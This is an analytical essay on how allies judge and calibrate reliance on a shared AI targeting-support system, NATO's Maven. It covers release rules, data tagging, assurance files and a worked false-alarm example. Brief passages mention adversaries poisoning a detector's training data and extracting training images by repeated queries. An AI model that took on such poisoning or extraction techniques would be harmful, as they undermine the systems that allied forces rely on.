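# Deciding how far to rely on a shared AI system in a military coalition

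## What partners share when they share an AI system

Countries that fight side by side do so as an alliance or a coalition. An alliance, such as the 32-member NATO, is a standing arrangement, usually under a treaty, whose members owe each other help. A coalition is a looser group that forms for a particular operation and may dissolve afterwards. The two overlap, because members of an alliance often make up the core of a coalition that other countries join. In both, each government decides what its own troops may do, and officers call the limits it sets national caveats.

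Coalition partners have long shared intelligence, though with considerable friction, and more recently they have begun to share the software that interprets it. A decision support system is software that gathers data from many sources, analyses it and presents it so that a commander can decide faster or better. In an AI-enabled version, machine-learning models do part of the analysis, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images, summarising reports or proposing courses of action. It becomes a shared AI system once the forces or staffs of more than one country use its outputs. The supplying partner is the country that provides or controls the system, or most of its data. A receiving partner uses the outputs without full access to the data, the design or the test records.

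That gap in access makes sharing a system harder than sharing a report. An officer who doubts a partner's report can call the analyst who wrote it. When the officer doubts a model's assessment, such as "this vehicle is a missile launcher", there is no author to call, and the people best able to explain it work for the supplying partner. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued more generally that AI may worsen the old difficulties of multinational cooperation, and that adversaries could use it to spread misinformation that makes allies doubt one another's commitments.

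### NATO's Maven Smart System

The main real-world example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. US forces had it first. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, they used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is more than one target every minute and a half on average, which suggests people had little time to check each output.

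The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought NATO's own version on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from writing the requirement to acquiring the system, among the fastest in NATO's history. The agency listed the system's functions as intelligence fusion (combining reports from many sources into one picture), targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and speeding up decisions.

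"Maven" is therefore the name of a platform that runs many different tools. It connects NATO's command and control systems and supports any AI model, including those of France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a SHAPE release reposted by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, the alliance's training centre in Norway. Military users also build their own applications on it. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reported more than 50 of them over the course of 2025, while AFCEA, a military communications association, gave a figure just below 50 in June 2026. It therefore makes little sense to ask how reliable Maven is as a whole, because a language model that summarises reports and a detector that picks out vehicles can fail at different rates and in different ways, even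 on the same platform.

In July 2026, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the system had more than 10,000 users in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. By the end of November, everyone in Allied Command Operations could use the system and all 32 nations had access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. But access does not guarantee use. David complained to Forces News of a "frozen middle" of officers, his own peers, who prefer to stick with PowerPoint.

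According to NATO's release, the system achieved "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Four days later, NCIA's acting chief operating officer confirmed in a letter to SHAPE that it had met that standard and all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. Separately, the NATO Security Accreditation Board granted full accreditation for the alliance's classified network. Press accounts describe the system's status differently. Forces News wrote that it reached "initial operating capability" in 2026, which is now out of date, while SIGNAL Media and Rozouvan both reported "full operational capability" in June, omitting "technical". The omission may matter because militaries usually reserve "full operational capability" for equipment that also has its trained people and working procedures in place. NATO's claim sounds narrower, although the release did not define "technical".

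None of this is direct evidence that the outputs are right. Security accreditation covers whether a system is safe to run on a secret network. NATO tested the platform for a year, including in a large exercise called Steadfast Deterrence, but NATO Joint Warfare Centre's account of that exercise is about automating its script and the opposing side's responses, and the release contains no error rates. A country that takes "full" to mean "accurate" is assuming something NATO did not claim.

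### Political obstacles and Lynch's questions

The broadest look at AI in coalitions so far is CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They examined four uses of AI-enabled decision support, with Maven as the running example:

- building a common operating picture, the shared map of who and what is where;
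- supporting coalition decisions about targets;
- speeding up foreign disclosure, the process by which a country decides what it may show to others;
- translating between languages.

The paper finds real advantages in all four. It describes staffs tracking national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets" and language barriers that have contributed to near-fatal incidents. But it concludes that the main obstacles to adoption are political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, technical and cybersecurity standards vary, and several allies face a backlash at home over contracts with American vendors, including Palantir. Approval can be faster, though. Security accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, but NATO Maven's took six months for the initial stage and a year for full approval.

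The evidence here comes from coalitions, which is rare in this field. However, it consists of use cases, which can show where adoption stalls but not how often officers believe a wrong output or dismiss a right one.

CSET's study lists "trust deficits" as an obstacle, both in coalition partners and in the technology itself. The two call for largely different remedies. A staff can doubt an assessment because the model is weak, or because it suspects that the country that provided the model is holding something back. Better test results may help with doubts about the model, but they will do much less for a staff that distrusts whoever ran the tests. The first of the study's four recommendations is to "build and calibrate confidence" in these systems. Calibrating is harder than building, because confidence can be too high as well as too low. An earlier CSET report, *AI for Military Decision-Making*,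 warned that a system which seems easy to use invites overreliance, and recommended that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use one.

NATO's members currently share commercial intelligence, such as satellite images bought from companies, through exceptions and workarounds. At an intelligence conference in Colorado in May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, argued that once AI has processed the data, it is no longer enough to ask who can share what. According to Military Times, he said an ally must also ask whose model it is, what data trained it, what assumptions its makers documented, what confidence threshold applies and in what context. A partner needs these answers to calibrate its reliance on a shared system.

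Lynch's remedy was a single AI model and interface for commercial and national partners across NATO. That would settle whose model it is. It would leave the threshold and the context open, because those depend on what the country using the output is about to do, where, and how much a mistake would harm it. The alliance can't simply impose an answer either. Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan pointed out in CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* that NATO has principles for responsible AI but no mechanism for enforcing AI standards on its members. Each country therefore decides for itself how far to rely on the system.

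### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" covers what people feel about a system, what they do with it and whether it deserves either. Research on automation separates these. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review and the standard treatment, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what people do with the system's output, whether they follow it, check it or set it aside. Trustworthiness, which Lee and See discuss as the automation's capabilities, is how well the system actually performs the task.

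Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because trust only partly determines reliance. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is too little time or because switching it on is not worth the effort. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Coalitions add a constraint that Lee and See did not consider. A national caveat may forbid an officer from acting on an assessment that the officer fully believes, and someone who observed only the behaviour would record it as distrust.

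People can rely on automation too much or too little, errors usually called misuse and disuse after a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse includes failing to monitor the automation or letting it bias decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. These are civilian cases in which one organisation owned the machine and employed the people, so they show that both errors happen but not how often either would happen among allies.

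David's frozen middle may be disuse, but a count of users cannot confirm it. Officers who ignore a tool that performs badly at their particular job are relying on it about as much as they should, and the count would not distinguish them from officers who neglect a tool that would help them.

Trust calibration means matching trust, and the reliance that follows from it, to how well the system performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They add two refinements that are useful with a platform like Maven. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a vehicle detector about equally over open desert and over forest, when it does far worse over forest, has poor resolution even if their trust is right on average. Functional specificity is whether a person trusts particular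 functions or the system as a whole. Someone with low specificity who has had a good experience with Maven's translations will trust its targeting too, although good translations are no reason to do so.

### One flagged truck, three partners

In an invented example, three countries share a system that examines images of trucks and flags those it classes as missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and raises false alarms on 5% of the other trucks. Partner A supplies the system and sees everything, including the images, the model and the test records. Partner B sees the outputs and the types of source behind them, such as satellite radar. Partner C sees only the outputs.

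An officer deciding whether to rely on a flag needs to know what share of flagged trucks are launchers. That share depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common launchers are among all the trucks. Suppose the system flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other trucks. If 100 out of 1,000 trucks are launchers, the system flags 90 launchers and 45 other trucks. Of those 135 flags, 90 are correct, so a flag is right about 67% of the time, even though the system detects 90% of launchers.

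The other third are false alarms, which do harm beyond the wasted effort. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who ignored the base rate when balancing false alarms against misses. A partner who expected nine in ten flags to be right, and finds that one in three is wrong, may well stop looking at them.

The system may also print a probability next to each flag. A calibrated probability matches frequency, so about 70% of all the cases given 70% prove true. If the system prints "90%" beside every flag in this example, the number is badly calibrated, and "67%" would be right. The reader's calibration is separate from the number's. An analyst in A's headquarters who has followed up several hundred flags may know that "90%" comes true two times in three, and rely on it accordingly. Conversely, an officer in C's headquarters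 may receive a correct "67%" and treat it as certain because the last three flags were launchers.

Within a single headquarters, an analyst who knows from experience how reliable a system is can often correct for a bad probability. A coalition partner that receives only the number can't do this. A's analysts know to mark down a reported 90%, but C does not. So the probability has to match the actual frequency before A shares it. The people who receive it also have to respond in proportion, unlike the officer who rounds 67% up to certainty. The probabilities must also separate launchers from other trucks. A system that gave each of the 1,000 trucks a 10% chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find one.

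The three partners are not equally placed to judge how far to trust the system. Lee and See sort the information that supports well-judged trust into purpose (what the automation is for), process (how it works) and performance (how well it works). Partner A has all of this. B knows a little about process, enough to doubt a flag from a source that often confuses trucks with launchers. C knows the purpose, but can learn about performance only if someone later tells it which flags were right. C can answer Lynch's questions about its own threshold and context, but has to ask A about the model, the training data and the assumptions.

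## Working out what each partner may see

In the truck example, partner C sees less than partner A because A's officials decided it should. Those officials follow written rules, and this account relies mainly on American ones because most of the public rules are American. The other evidence is officials' statements and policy essays about coalitions. These sources show what partners lose and why, but they include no experiment on how the loss changes partners' judgement.

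### Classification, release and the tear line

A classification level reflects how much harm a leak would do. The United States uses CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, allows officials to classify information only if its disclosure could cause identifiable or describable damage to national security. When in significant doubt about the level, they should pick the lower one. Other countries define their levels differently. Britain's are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, according to Forces News, so the American CONFIDENTIAL has no exact British equivalent. NATO has four levels, from NATO RESTRICTED up to COSMIC TOP SECRET.

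US agencies add separate markings to show which countries may see information, because the classification level does not settle this. According to a DoD pamphlet, NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars an agency from giving the information in any form to foreign governments or coalition partners without disclosure approval. REL TO lists the countries or multinational forces that may have it. ORCON ("originator control") requires anyone who receives the information to ask the agency that produced it before passing it on. RELIDO lets a disclosure officer decide on release without consulting the originator. US agencies treat analytic products they have issued since June 2010 as RELIDO if the products carry no release marking.

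Although the American default leans towards sharing on paper, practice seems to lean the other way. Byman (2025), in an essay for CSIS, wrote that the release system puts security ahead of sharing and often defaults to NOFORN even when the information involves no highly sensitive sources or methods. The *Commander and Staff Guide to the Mission Partner Environment*, from the US Army's lessons-learned centre (CALL), advises commanders to avoid overusing NOFORN networks and US-only meetings, and warns that over-classification can damage trust.

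These national restrictions also apply in NATO, where a country that shares intelligence can limit how the alliance uses it or passes it on. For commercial intelligence, Lynch asked for new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and releasability rules, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026).

Officials who can't release a whole secret report can often release a tear line, a version that gives the report's substance without its sources and methods. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, the US directive on the subject, requires the facts and judgements to stay consistent with the original. Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tear line and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which must involve an imminent threat to the United States or US persons. A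 coalition partner's own emergency may not qualify. Even 24 hours is slow for AI-assisted targeting at the pace US forces reached with Maven in Iran.

The directive requires an agency to tell the recipients of a tear line when it changes its view of the source's credibility. A similar duty would suit shared AI well. If a detector's false alarm rate turned out to be higher than A believed, A would have to tell every partner holding one of the detector's flags.

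### From the sensor to the receiving partner

Suppose one of A's radar satellites passes over a road and the shared system flags a truck there as a missile launcher. Much of the information behind that flag can be lost before the flag reaches C.

A country may withhold a satellite image from its partners because the image would reveal how sharp the satellite's pictures are. Old equipment also limits what partners can share. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* explains that Link 16, NATO's battlefield data link, carries "tracks", meaning targets that a sensor has already identified, because raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. Each radar discards the echoes it can't confidently identify, even though another country's sensor might have helped identify them. A partner that receives only finished detections can question them but can't look for what the system missed. This technical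 obstacle is shrinking. In a four-day experiment in Romania, US Air Force and allied personnel combined data from three manufacturers' radars into one air picture without modifying the equipment, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*.

A may also remove the source, to stop an adversary from working out how A got the information. B then could not give less weight to flags from weaker sensors, and neither B nor C could tell whether two agreeing reports rest on the same image. A can often describe the source more vaguely instead. ODNI has called for guidance on describing sources at several classification levels, so that "satellite radar" could replace the satellite's name.

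Exact positions and times can reveal which satellite was overhead, so A might round them. But if A gives only a 10-kilometre square, C has to search 100 square kilometres with its own drones. Rounding also hides the surroundings, which would help C estimate the base rate, since launchers are more likely to be found beside a missile garrison than outside a supermarket depot.

The next item is the explanation, meaning whatever the system gives to support its flag, such as a box around the part of the truck that looks like a launch tube. An officer may notice that the box surrounds a crane, but without the box even a crude mistake looks the same as a good detection.

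Losing the test record causes a different problem, because the partner can no longer work out how likely a flag is to be right. In the earlier case of 100 launchers among 1,000 trucks, C might know that the system finds 90% of launchers but not how often it raises false alarms. If the system wrongly flags 1% of the other trucks, 91% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 20%, only 33% are right, even though it still finds 90% of launchers.

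Finally, A may withhold the error history, the record of which earlier flags proved right. Confirming a flag often takes a second secret source, so the outcome can be more sensitive than the flag. But a partner that never learns the outcomes can receive flags for years without getting better at judging them.

### Tags on data and walls around networks

Rules about who may see what used to depend heavily on people remembering them. NATO Maven enforces some of them in software. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI at Task Force Maven, gave SIGNAL Media the example of a commercial image that a country supplies on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Lubecke can add a "not for targeting" tag to the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file, and the image never appears in the targeting tools. Maven binds such rules cryptographically to each data object,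 so they stay with the data as it moves between connected systems. The NATO staff who own the data set the rules.

Identity-based permissions apply the same idea to people. The system checks who a user is and what that person needs to know before granting access to anything. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), David claimed that NATO has "the most advanced platform now within the alliance" for this.

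Tags are a better safeguard than trusting people not to forward an email, but they can also hide evidence that a partner needs. If the tagged image shows that the "launcher" is a crane, the targeting officer won't see the image and may conclude that nothing contradicts the flag. A notice that the system has withheld something would help, at least where the image's existence isn't secret. The tag also has to carry over from the image to any output a model produces from it. Otherwise a detector could process a "not for targeting" image and put its flag in the targeting queue, so the restriction would fail even though nobody had broken a rule.

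The older approach protects the network rather than each item on it. Lubecke criticised this as a "walled garden" in which anyone who gets past the wall can access everything. The Mission Partner Environment, the US military's framework for working with allies and other outside partners, developed around such networks. CALL describes each instance of it as a circle of trust in which all partners share information at one security level. The environment has a permanent form, which the United States owns and runs, and a temporary form for a particular operation. The temporary form allows more risk and can include partners nobody planned for.

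A single level lets officers inside the circle work from the same material, so if two of them disagree about a truck, they are judging the same evidence. With permissions on each object, two officers can see different things in what both call the common operating picture. But a single level excludes whatever any one member may not see, which may well include the best evidence.

The Mission Partner Environment is moving towards protecting each item. In June 2026 Jenniffer Minks, who leads communications for the US Joint Staff, urged industry to adopt ACP 240, a standard for NATO and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It covers encryption, access controls and a common metadata format, according to AFCEA's *What the J6 Wants You To Know* (2026). Minks also said that if allies get data security right, they need not worry about how effective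 AI will be in a coalition. That claim is too strong, because a flag can be wrong even when good tags ensure that the right people see it.

Neubauer (2024) made a more basic objection in *Radical Transparency*, a paper for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Neubauer argued that the underlying problem is that the United States does not trust its partners enough to give them raw intelligence, and that the Mission Partner Environment's modern security does nothing to change this. Tags have the same limit, since they may reassure an owner who fears accidents but not one who doubts the partner.

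### Software that helps decide what to release

Somebody still has to decide what to put in each tag. Foreign disclosure officers do this by comparing a document with the guidance for each country. That guidance is complex, and CSET sees an advantage in using AI to manage it. According to CSIS, Palantir already lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among Maven's six baseline capabilities.

Such a tool can release something it should have held back, or hold back something it could have released. CSET's summary gives no error rates for either, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 reports are waiting and 100 of them contain something a partner must not see. If the tool blocks 95 of those 100 and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 9,900, it releases five reports it should have held back and blocks 495 it could have released. About 84% of the reports it blocks would then be harmless.

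The five leaks are the more dangerous errors, since nobody can take a secret back. They are also the errors that someone is likely to notice and be held responsible for, whereas partners can't complain about 495 reports they don't know exist. An agency that tuned the tool by the complaints it received would therefore make it more and more cautious. A model trained on past American decisions would presumably also reproduce the NOFORN habit that Byman describes.

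Checking documents one at a time can also miss secrets that an AI system could infer by combining them, even though no single document contains them. A blog at Canisius University gives the example of a language model that has taken in reports of troop movements, sensor readings from the same place and dates, and technical documents about the sensor. A tool that rewrites a report for wider release could also distort it, for example by dropping the word "possibly" while removing the source. The new version would reveal nothing secret, but it would break the rule that a tear line must match the original.

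### Whether a model inherits the secrecy of its training data

If A trains a detector on secret images, are the detector and its flags secret too? The question has become practical because the Pentagon plans to have AI companies train copies of their models on classified data inside accredited data centres, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

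Public American rules do not directly answer this question. The closest provision is in ODNI's 2013 directive, under which control markings carry over to "any new format or medium which incorporates the information" unless the originator agrees otherwise. A flag that gives the position of a truck seen only in a NOFORN image fits that wording fairly well. It is much less clear whether a model "incorporates" the thousands of images it was trained on, and the directive predates the current generation of AI.

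Newer guidance has not closed the gap. An October 2024 White House policy called for guidance on AI challenges "associated with classification and compartmentalization", according to Biometric Update's *White House issues policy directive on defense intelligence use of AI*. In March 2026, the US office that oversees the classification system issued a notice confirming that the existing rules apply to AI and forbidding staff to enter classified information into systems not accredited for it (ISOO, 2026). But the notice covers only what goes into an AI system, not the status of a trained model or its outputs.

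Arguments by analogy can be made both for and against classifying a model at the same level as its training data. The Spokesman-Review reported that US guidance from 2024 addressed a related privacy question, saying that an intelligence agency's acquisition of a model trained on Americans' data does not generally count as collecting the data. That treats the model as separate from what it learned. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a company blog with no official standing, asserts that models inherit the classification of their training data because attackers can extract some of it. An attacker who queries a model repeatedly may be able to work out whether a particular image was in the training set, or even approximate the image.

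The leakage is a good reason for caution about handing over the model, but a weaker reason for withholding a single flag, which gives an attacker far less to work with. A supplying partner may therefore share the model's outputs but keep the model. Its partners then can't inspect the model, although there are ways to test one without exchanging data.

### When the evidence has to stay behind

If A can't release the image, it can write a summary, find a releasable substitute, show the evidence to a cleared representative of the other country, or share nothing.

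A summary takes little effort to produce and protects the source, but partners have to believe it without being given reasons. Neubauer argued from the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that partners value observable data significantly more than analytic judgements without it. The United States had what amounted to the invasion plan, but senior officials were reluctant to explain how they knew, and other governments found the warning hard to trust, partly because of the intelligence failures over Iraq in 2003. The argument is plausible but rests largely on one case. The American warning also became far more convincing once the invasion began, so some of the trust that followed may have come from the United States being right rather than from it showing the data.

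Neubauer's remedy is commercial intelligence, such as satellite images that A can buy and pass on without exposing its own sources. B could then look at the flagged truck for itself. But a commercial photograph from the day before may show a different truck, and it wouldn't show B what the detector picked up in the radar image. Commercial images may also come with restrictions, as in Lubecke's example of one that was "not for targeting". Such an image might convince B that the truck is a launcher, but B wouldn't be allowed to use it in a strike.

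Showing the evidence to a representative works better for a few important cases than for a stream of flags. The US marking DISPLAY ONLY lets a foreign partner see information without receiving a copy. A liaison officer from C could study the image, ask Lynch's questions about the model, and tell C's commander whether the flag looks sound. The commander still sees no evidence, but gets the judgement of someone who answers to C. One officer can't do this for hundreds of flags a day. Neubauer also warned that limiting access to particular people or groups recreates the isolated pockets of knowledge that the 9/11 Commission criticised.

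Sharing nothing protects the source completely but may leave C's troops within range of a launcher that A knows about. It can still be the better choice when the flag is weak and C would have no way of knowing that it is weak.

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on military transformation, thinks the alliance shares too little. "We already have the technology," he told reporters in Brussels on 25 November 2026, but he said the alliance lacks the ability to share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. In the same briefing, he called keeping secrets in a commercial cloud a major problem. He said an ally need not share everything it has, because AI can pick out the useful information and hide the rest, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported from the news agency AFP.

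Strict rules help protect sources, which may be lost once exposed. An adversary who works out how A found the truck can hide the next one, and then every partner loses, including those who wanted more sharing. Countries that expect leaks will also supply less. Vandier's selective sharing takes these risks into account, but it could easily remove what a partner needs to judge the output. Software told to send "the useful information" would probably keep the truck's position and drop the false alarm rate. Sharing that rate wouldn't reveal which satellite A used, but it could still help an enemy, who would park in forest after learning that the detector does badly there. A could compromise by releasing a single rate for conditions like the present ones, without the full breakdown by terrain.

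The table applies all this to the flagged truck, with the system again printing "90%" where "67%" would be right.

| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "Missile launcher, 90%" | "Missile launcher, 90%" | "Missile launcher, 90%" |
| Image | Full radar image | Withheld | Withheld |
| Source | Named satellite | "Satellite radar" | Withheld |
| Position and time | Exact | To the nearest kilometre and hour | 10-kilometre square, "today" |
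| Explanation | Box around the suspected launch tube | Withheld | Withheld |
| Test record | Finds 90% of launchers, flags 5% of other trucks | Withheld | Withheld |
| Error history | About two in three flags proved right | Only the flags B has checked itself | None |
| What the partner can do | Read "90%" as about 67% and check the image for a crane | Allow for radar's known confusions and send a drone | Accept the number, ignore it or ask A |
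| Most useful extra release | None needed | A commercial image of the same truck | "About 67% of flags like this prove right" |

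## Judging another country's proof that the system works

Even if A never shows C the image behind a flag, it may be willing to share evidence that the detector works. Militaries call this assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes it as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The written argument and evidence form an assurance file. Countries disagree about how much proof the file should contain, so one that satisfies A's ministry may not satisfy C's.

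The evidence on this subject comes from national policies, NATO statements and press reports. None of it measures whether reading a partner's file improves anyone's judgement of a system.

### What belongs in the file

A useful file for the truck detector might contain these entries, all of them invented:

| Part of the file | A's entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Pointing analysts to trucks that may be missile launchers |
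| Test conditions | 1,000 trucks in open desert, 100 of them launchers, seen by one type of radar satellite |
| Error rates | Found 90 of the 100 launchers and flagged 45 of the 900 other trucks |
| Known failures | Mistakes cranes for launchers and does badly in forest |
| Security review | Approved for A's secret network |
| Approving authority | A's army intelligence directorate, for version 3 only |

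The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude from the error rates. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was built for. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936, warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain, or free of errors inside it. C can therefore infer very little about how the system will perform in a forest from its results in a desert.

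Error rates should be reported with the number of cases behind them. Finding 9 launchers out of 10 and finding 90 out of 100 both give a rate of 90%. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98% in the first test, and from 83% to 94% in the second. How far the rate can be trusted also depends on who held the test images. JSP 936 requires one set of data for training the model, another for the developers' own tests and a third for a separate team to verify the result. If A's developers tuned the detector on the same images they used to score it, the 90% is probably too high.

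The list of known failures may be the most useful entry, but it is also the one A has the most reason to withhold, since an enemy could exploit every item. C should be suspicious if the entry is blank, because it is more likely that nobody looked for failures than that there are none.

In the United States, the security review leads to an authorization to operate, an official's decision that running the system on a network carries an acceptable security risk. The review, like NATO Maven's accreditation, is not evidence of accuracy, though security and accuracy overlap a little. JSP 936 requires security analysts to consider adversaries who tamper with training data, and an enemy who did so could teach a detector to ignore its launchers.

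Finally, the approving authority accepted the risk on A's behalf. A's directorate presumably weighed how much a mistake would harm A. If C's troops are the ones within range of the launchers, C has to weigh the risk to them itself.

### British rules and British practice

JSP 936 binds the whole Ministry of Defence. Its central rule, that confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", is close to a definition of trust calibration. Individual organisations can approve minor and moderate ethical risks, while severe and critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

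The directive lists what must accompany a model, including its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses, so a country that receives a British model can ask for this material knowing that it should exist. Before Britain uses another country's AI, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the ministry must have as much confidence in it as in a system built at home. If the supplier has good reasons for not giving full access, staff should find another way to understand the system well enough.

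Public American rules leave open how to classify a model developed with classified data, but Britain's JSP 936 gives the model at least the same classification as the data. An ally may therefore find it easier to get a British model's test record than to get the model and test it.

The ministry's practice is some way behind the directive. The directive's cover note describes much of it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". About a year later, *Laying the Groundwork* said the ministry's implementation was at "a formative stage" and that the biggest challenge was the supply of qualified people. The report draws on annual statements from Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee AI in each part of the ministry but do not test or certify systems. A statement from one of them may show that an organisation manages AI carefully, but C would still need the detector's test record.

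### The American case for speed

The US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum that the secretary issued on 9 January, has very different priorities. It tells the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach American forces within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

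It is unclear how far this weakens testing. The memorandum orders officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, network authorizations, and test and evaluation, among other things. Literally, this means removing whatever slows testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is one of the obstacles. A receiving partner can't tell from the text which tests a model went through, so it has to ask.

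The argument for speed is that military AI is a race and forces using a model several months old are giving up an advantage. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what a model does and what people want from it. The argument has some force, because if a newer detector finds launchers that the old one misses, every month of paperwork leaves troops exposed to them. Operators also find failures that laboratory tests don't, and the memorandum calls for their feedback within days. The British ministry also warns in *Laying the Groundwork* that poor assurance can lead to using a system too late as well as too soon.

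Critics can reply that a newer model is not necessarily better at every task. JSP 936 requires testers to check old abilities as well as new ones after an update, because retraining can make a model lose some of them. Thirty days leaves little time for these checks, especially for rare cases. Another problem is that the memorandum bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Usage measures reliance, so a detector that everyone trusted too much would score well on usage.

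Replacing models quickly is also a worse trade-off for C than for A. A's operators use the new model every day and can see where it fails. C receives the new model's flags without that experience, and any test record C has covers the old model. An ally whose review took six months, as the first stage of NATO Maven's accreditation did, could easily finish after American forces had moved on to another model.

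### NATO's missing standard

A common standard would spare allies much of this work, and NATO promised one. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which guides how the alliance applies its principles of responsible use, began drafting a certification standard in February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. In November 2024, JSP 936 still described the standard as in development. NATO does not appear to have issued it publicly since.

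Even a finished standard might not give C what it needs. Its stated aim is to keep AI projects in line with international law and the alliance's values, with some quality controls. A project could meet the standard without publishing an error rate for forests. The board's other tools are fairly lenient. According to NATO, the leaders of its own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles, and member countries may choose whether to use the board's toolkits.

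The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military equipment together, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. The paper is advisory, so it doesn't require any ministry to produce an assurance file. The EU's AI Act doesn't require one either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What "reliable" can mean

Without a common standard, two countries can agree that a system is reliable while using different evidence. JSP 936 defines a reliable system as one whose behaviour meets the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria", but somebody has to choose those criteria. One approach the directive allows is to require only that the AI perform at least as well as whatever it replaces.

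Suppose A's analysts used to find 80% of launchers by eye. A detector that finds 90% is an improvement, and A can honestly call it reliable. But if C's analysts find 95% in terrain they know well, replacing them with the detector would make C worse at finding launchers. Both countries could apply the same rule correctly to the same detector and reach opposite conclusions.

"Reliable" can also cover more than accuracy. Britain's principle of reliability includes security and robustness, so a British official might use the word partly to mean that a system resists attack, while a network engineer might mean only that it rarely goes offline. "Robust" is just as unclear. JSP 936 uses it to mean coping with inputs outside the intended design, while the American memorandum describes commercial models as getting "more robust every day" without giving a measure. C's best response to any of these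 adjectives is to ask what A measured, where, and compared with what.

### NATO's planned quality badge

Countries can avoid repeating each other's tests through mutual recognition, in which one accepts another's results. NATO is planning a version of this for counter-drone systems. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*, a system would earn a badge by going through agreed tests at one of NATO's innovation ranges. NATO prefers this form of quality assurance to formal certification, which would be too slow.

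The badge gives a score from one to ten for each use case, such as protecting a convoy or a border, instead of a pass or fail. A country guarding a border can then ignore a poor score for convoys. National authorities lead the test ranges, and NATO's *Innovation Support Mechanisms* lists producing "credible and transferable evidence" as one of their purposes. To keep the scores comparable, observers from the other ranges attend each test. This should make it harder for a host country to be lenient with its own companies, but observers can only confirm that the test followed the agreed method. A system tested in a Latvian forest may still perform differently where the buyer will use it.

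Each badge applies to the configuration tested at the range. Significant changes require a new test, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO has a counter drone problem*, but in mid-2026 NATO was still negotiating with its members over how large a change counts as significant. Defense News' *NATO to cultivate vetted counter drone vendor pool* (2026) reported that NATO hoped to hold test campaigns about every six weeks, and that companies could return for a new badge whenever they changed their systems.

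NATO expected to award the first badges in a pilot in September 2026. No public report confirms that the pilot took place or that NATO cancelled it. The marketplace that the badge is meant to support opened on 5 November. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that it offers 16 systems from five companies. In July, NATO (2026) had promised that the marketplace would ensure systems were "NATO-tested".

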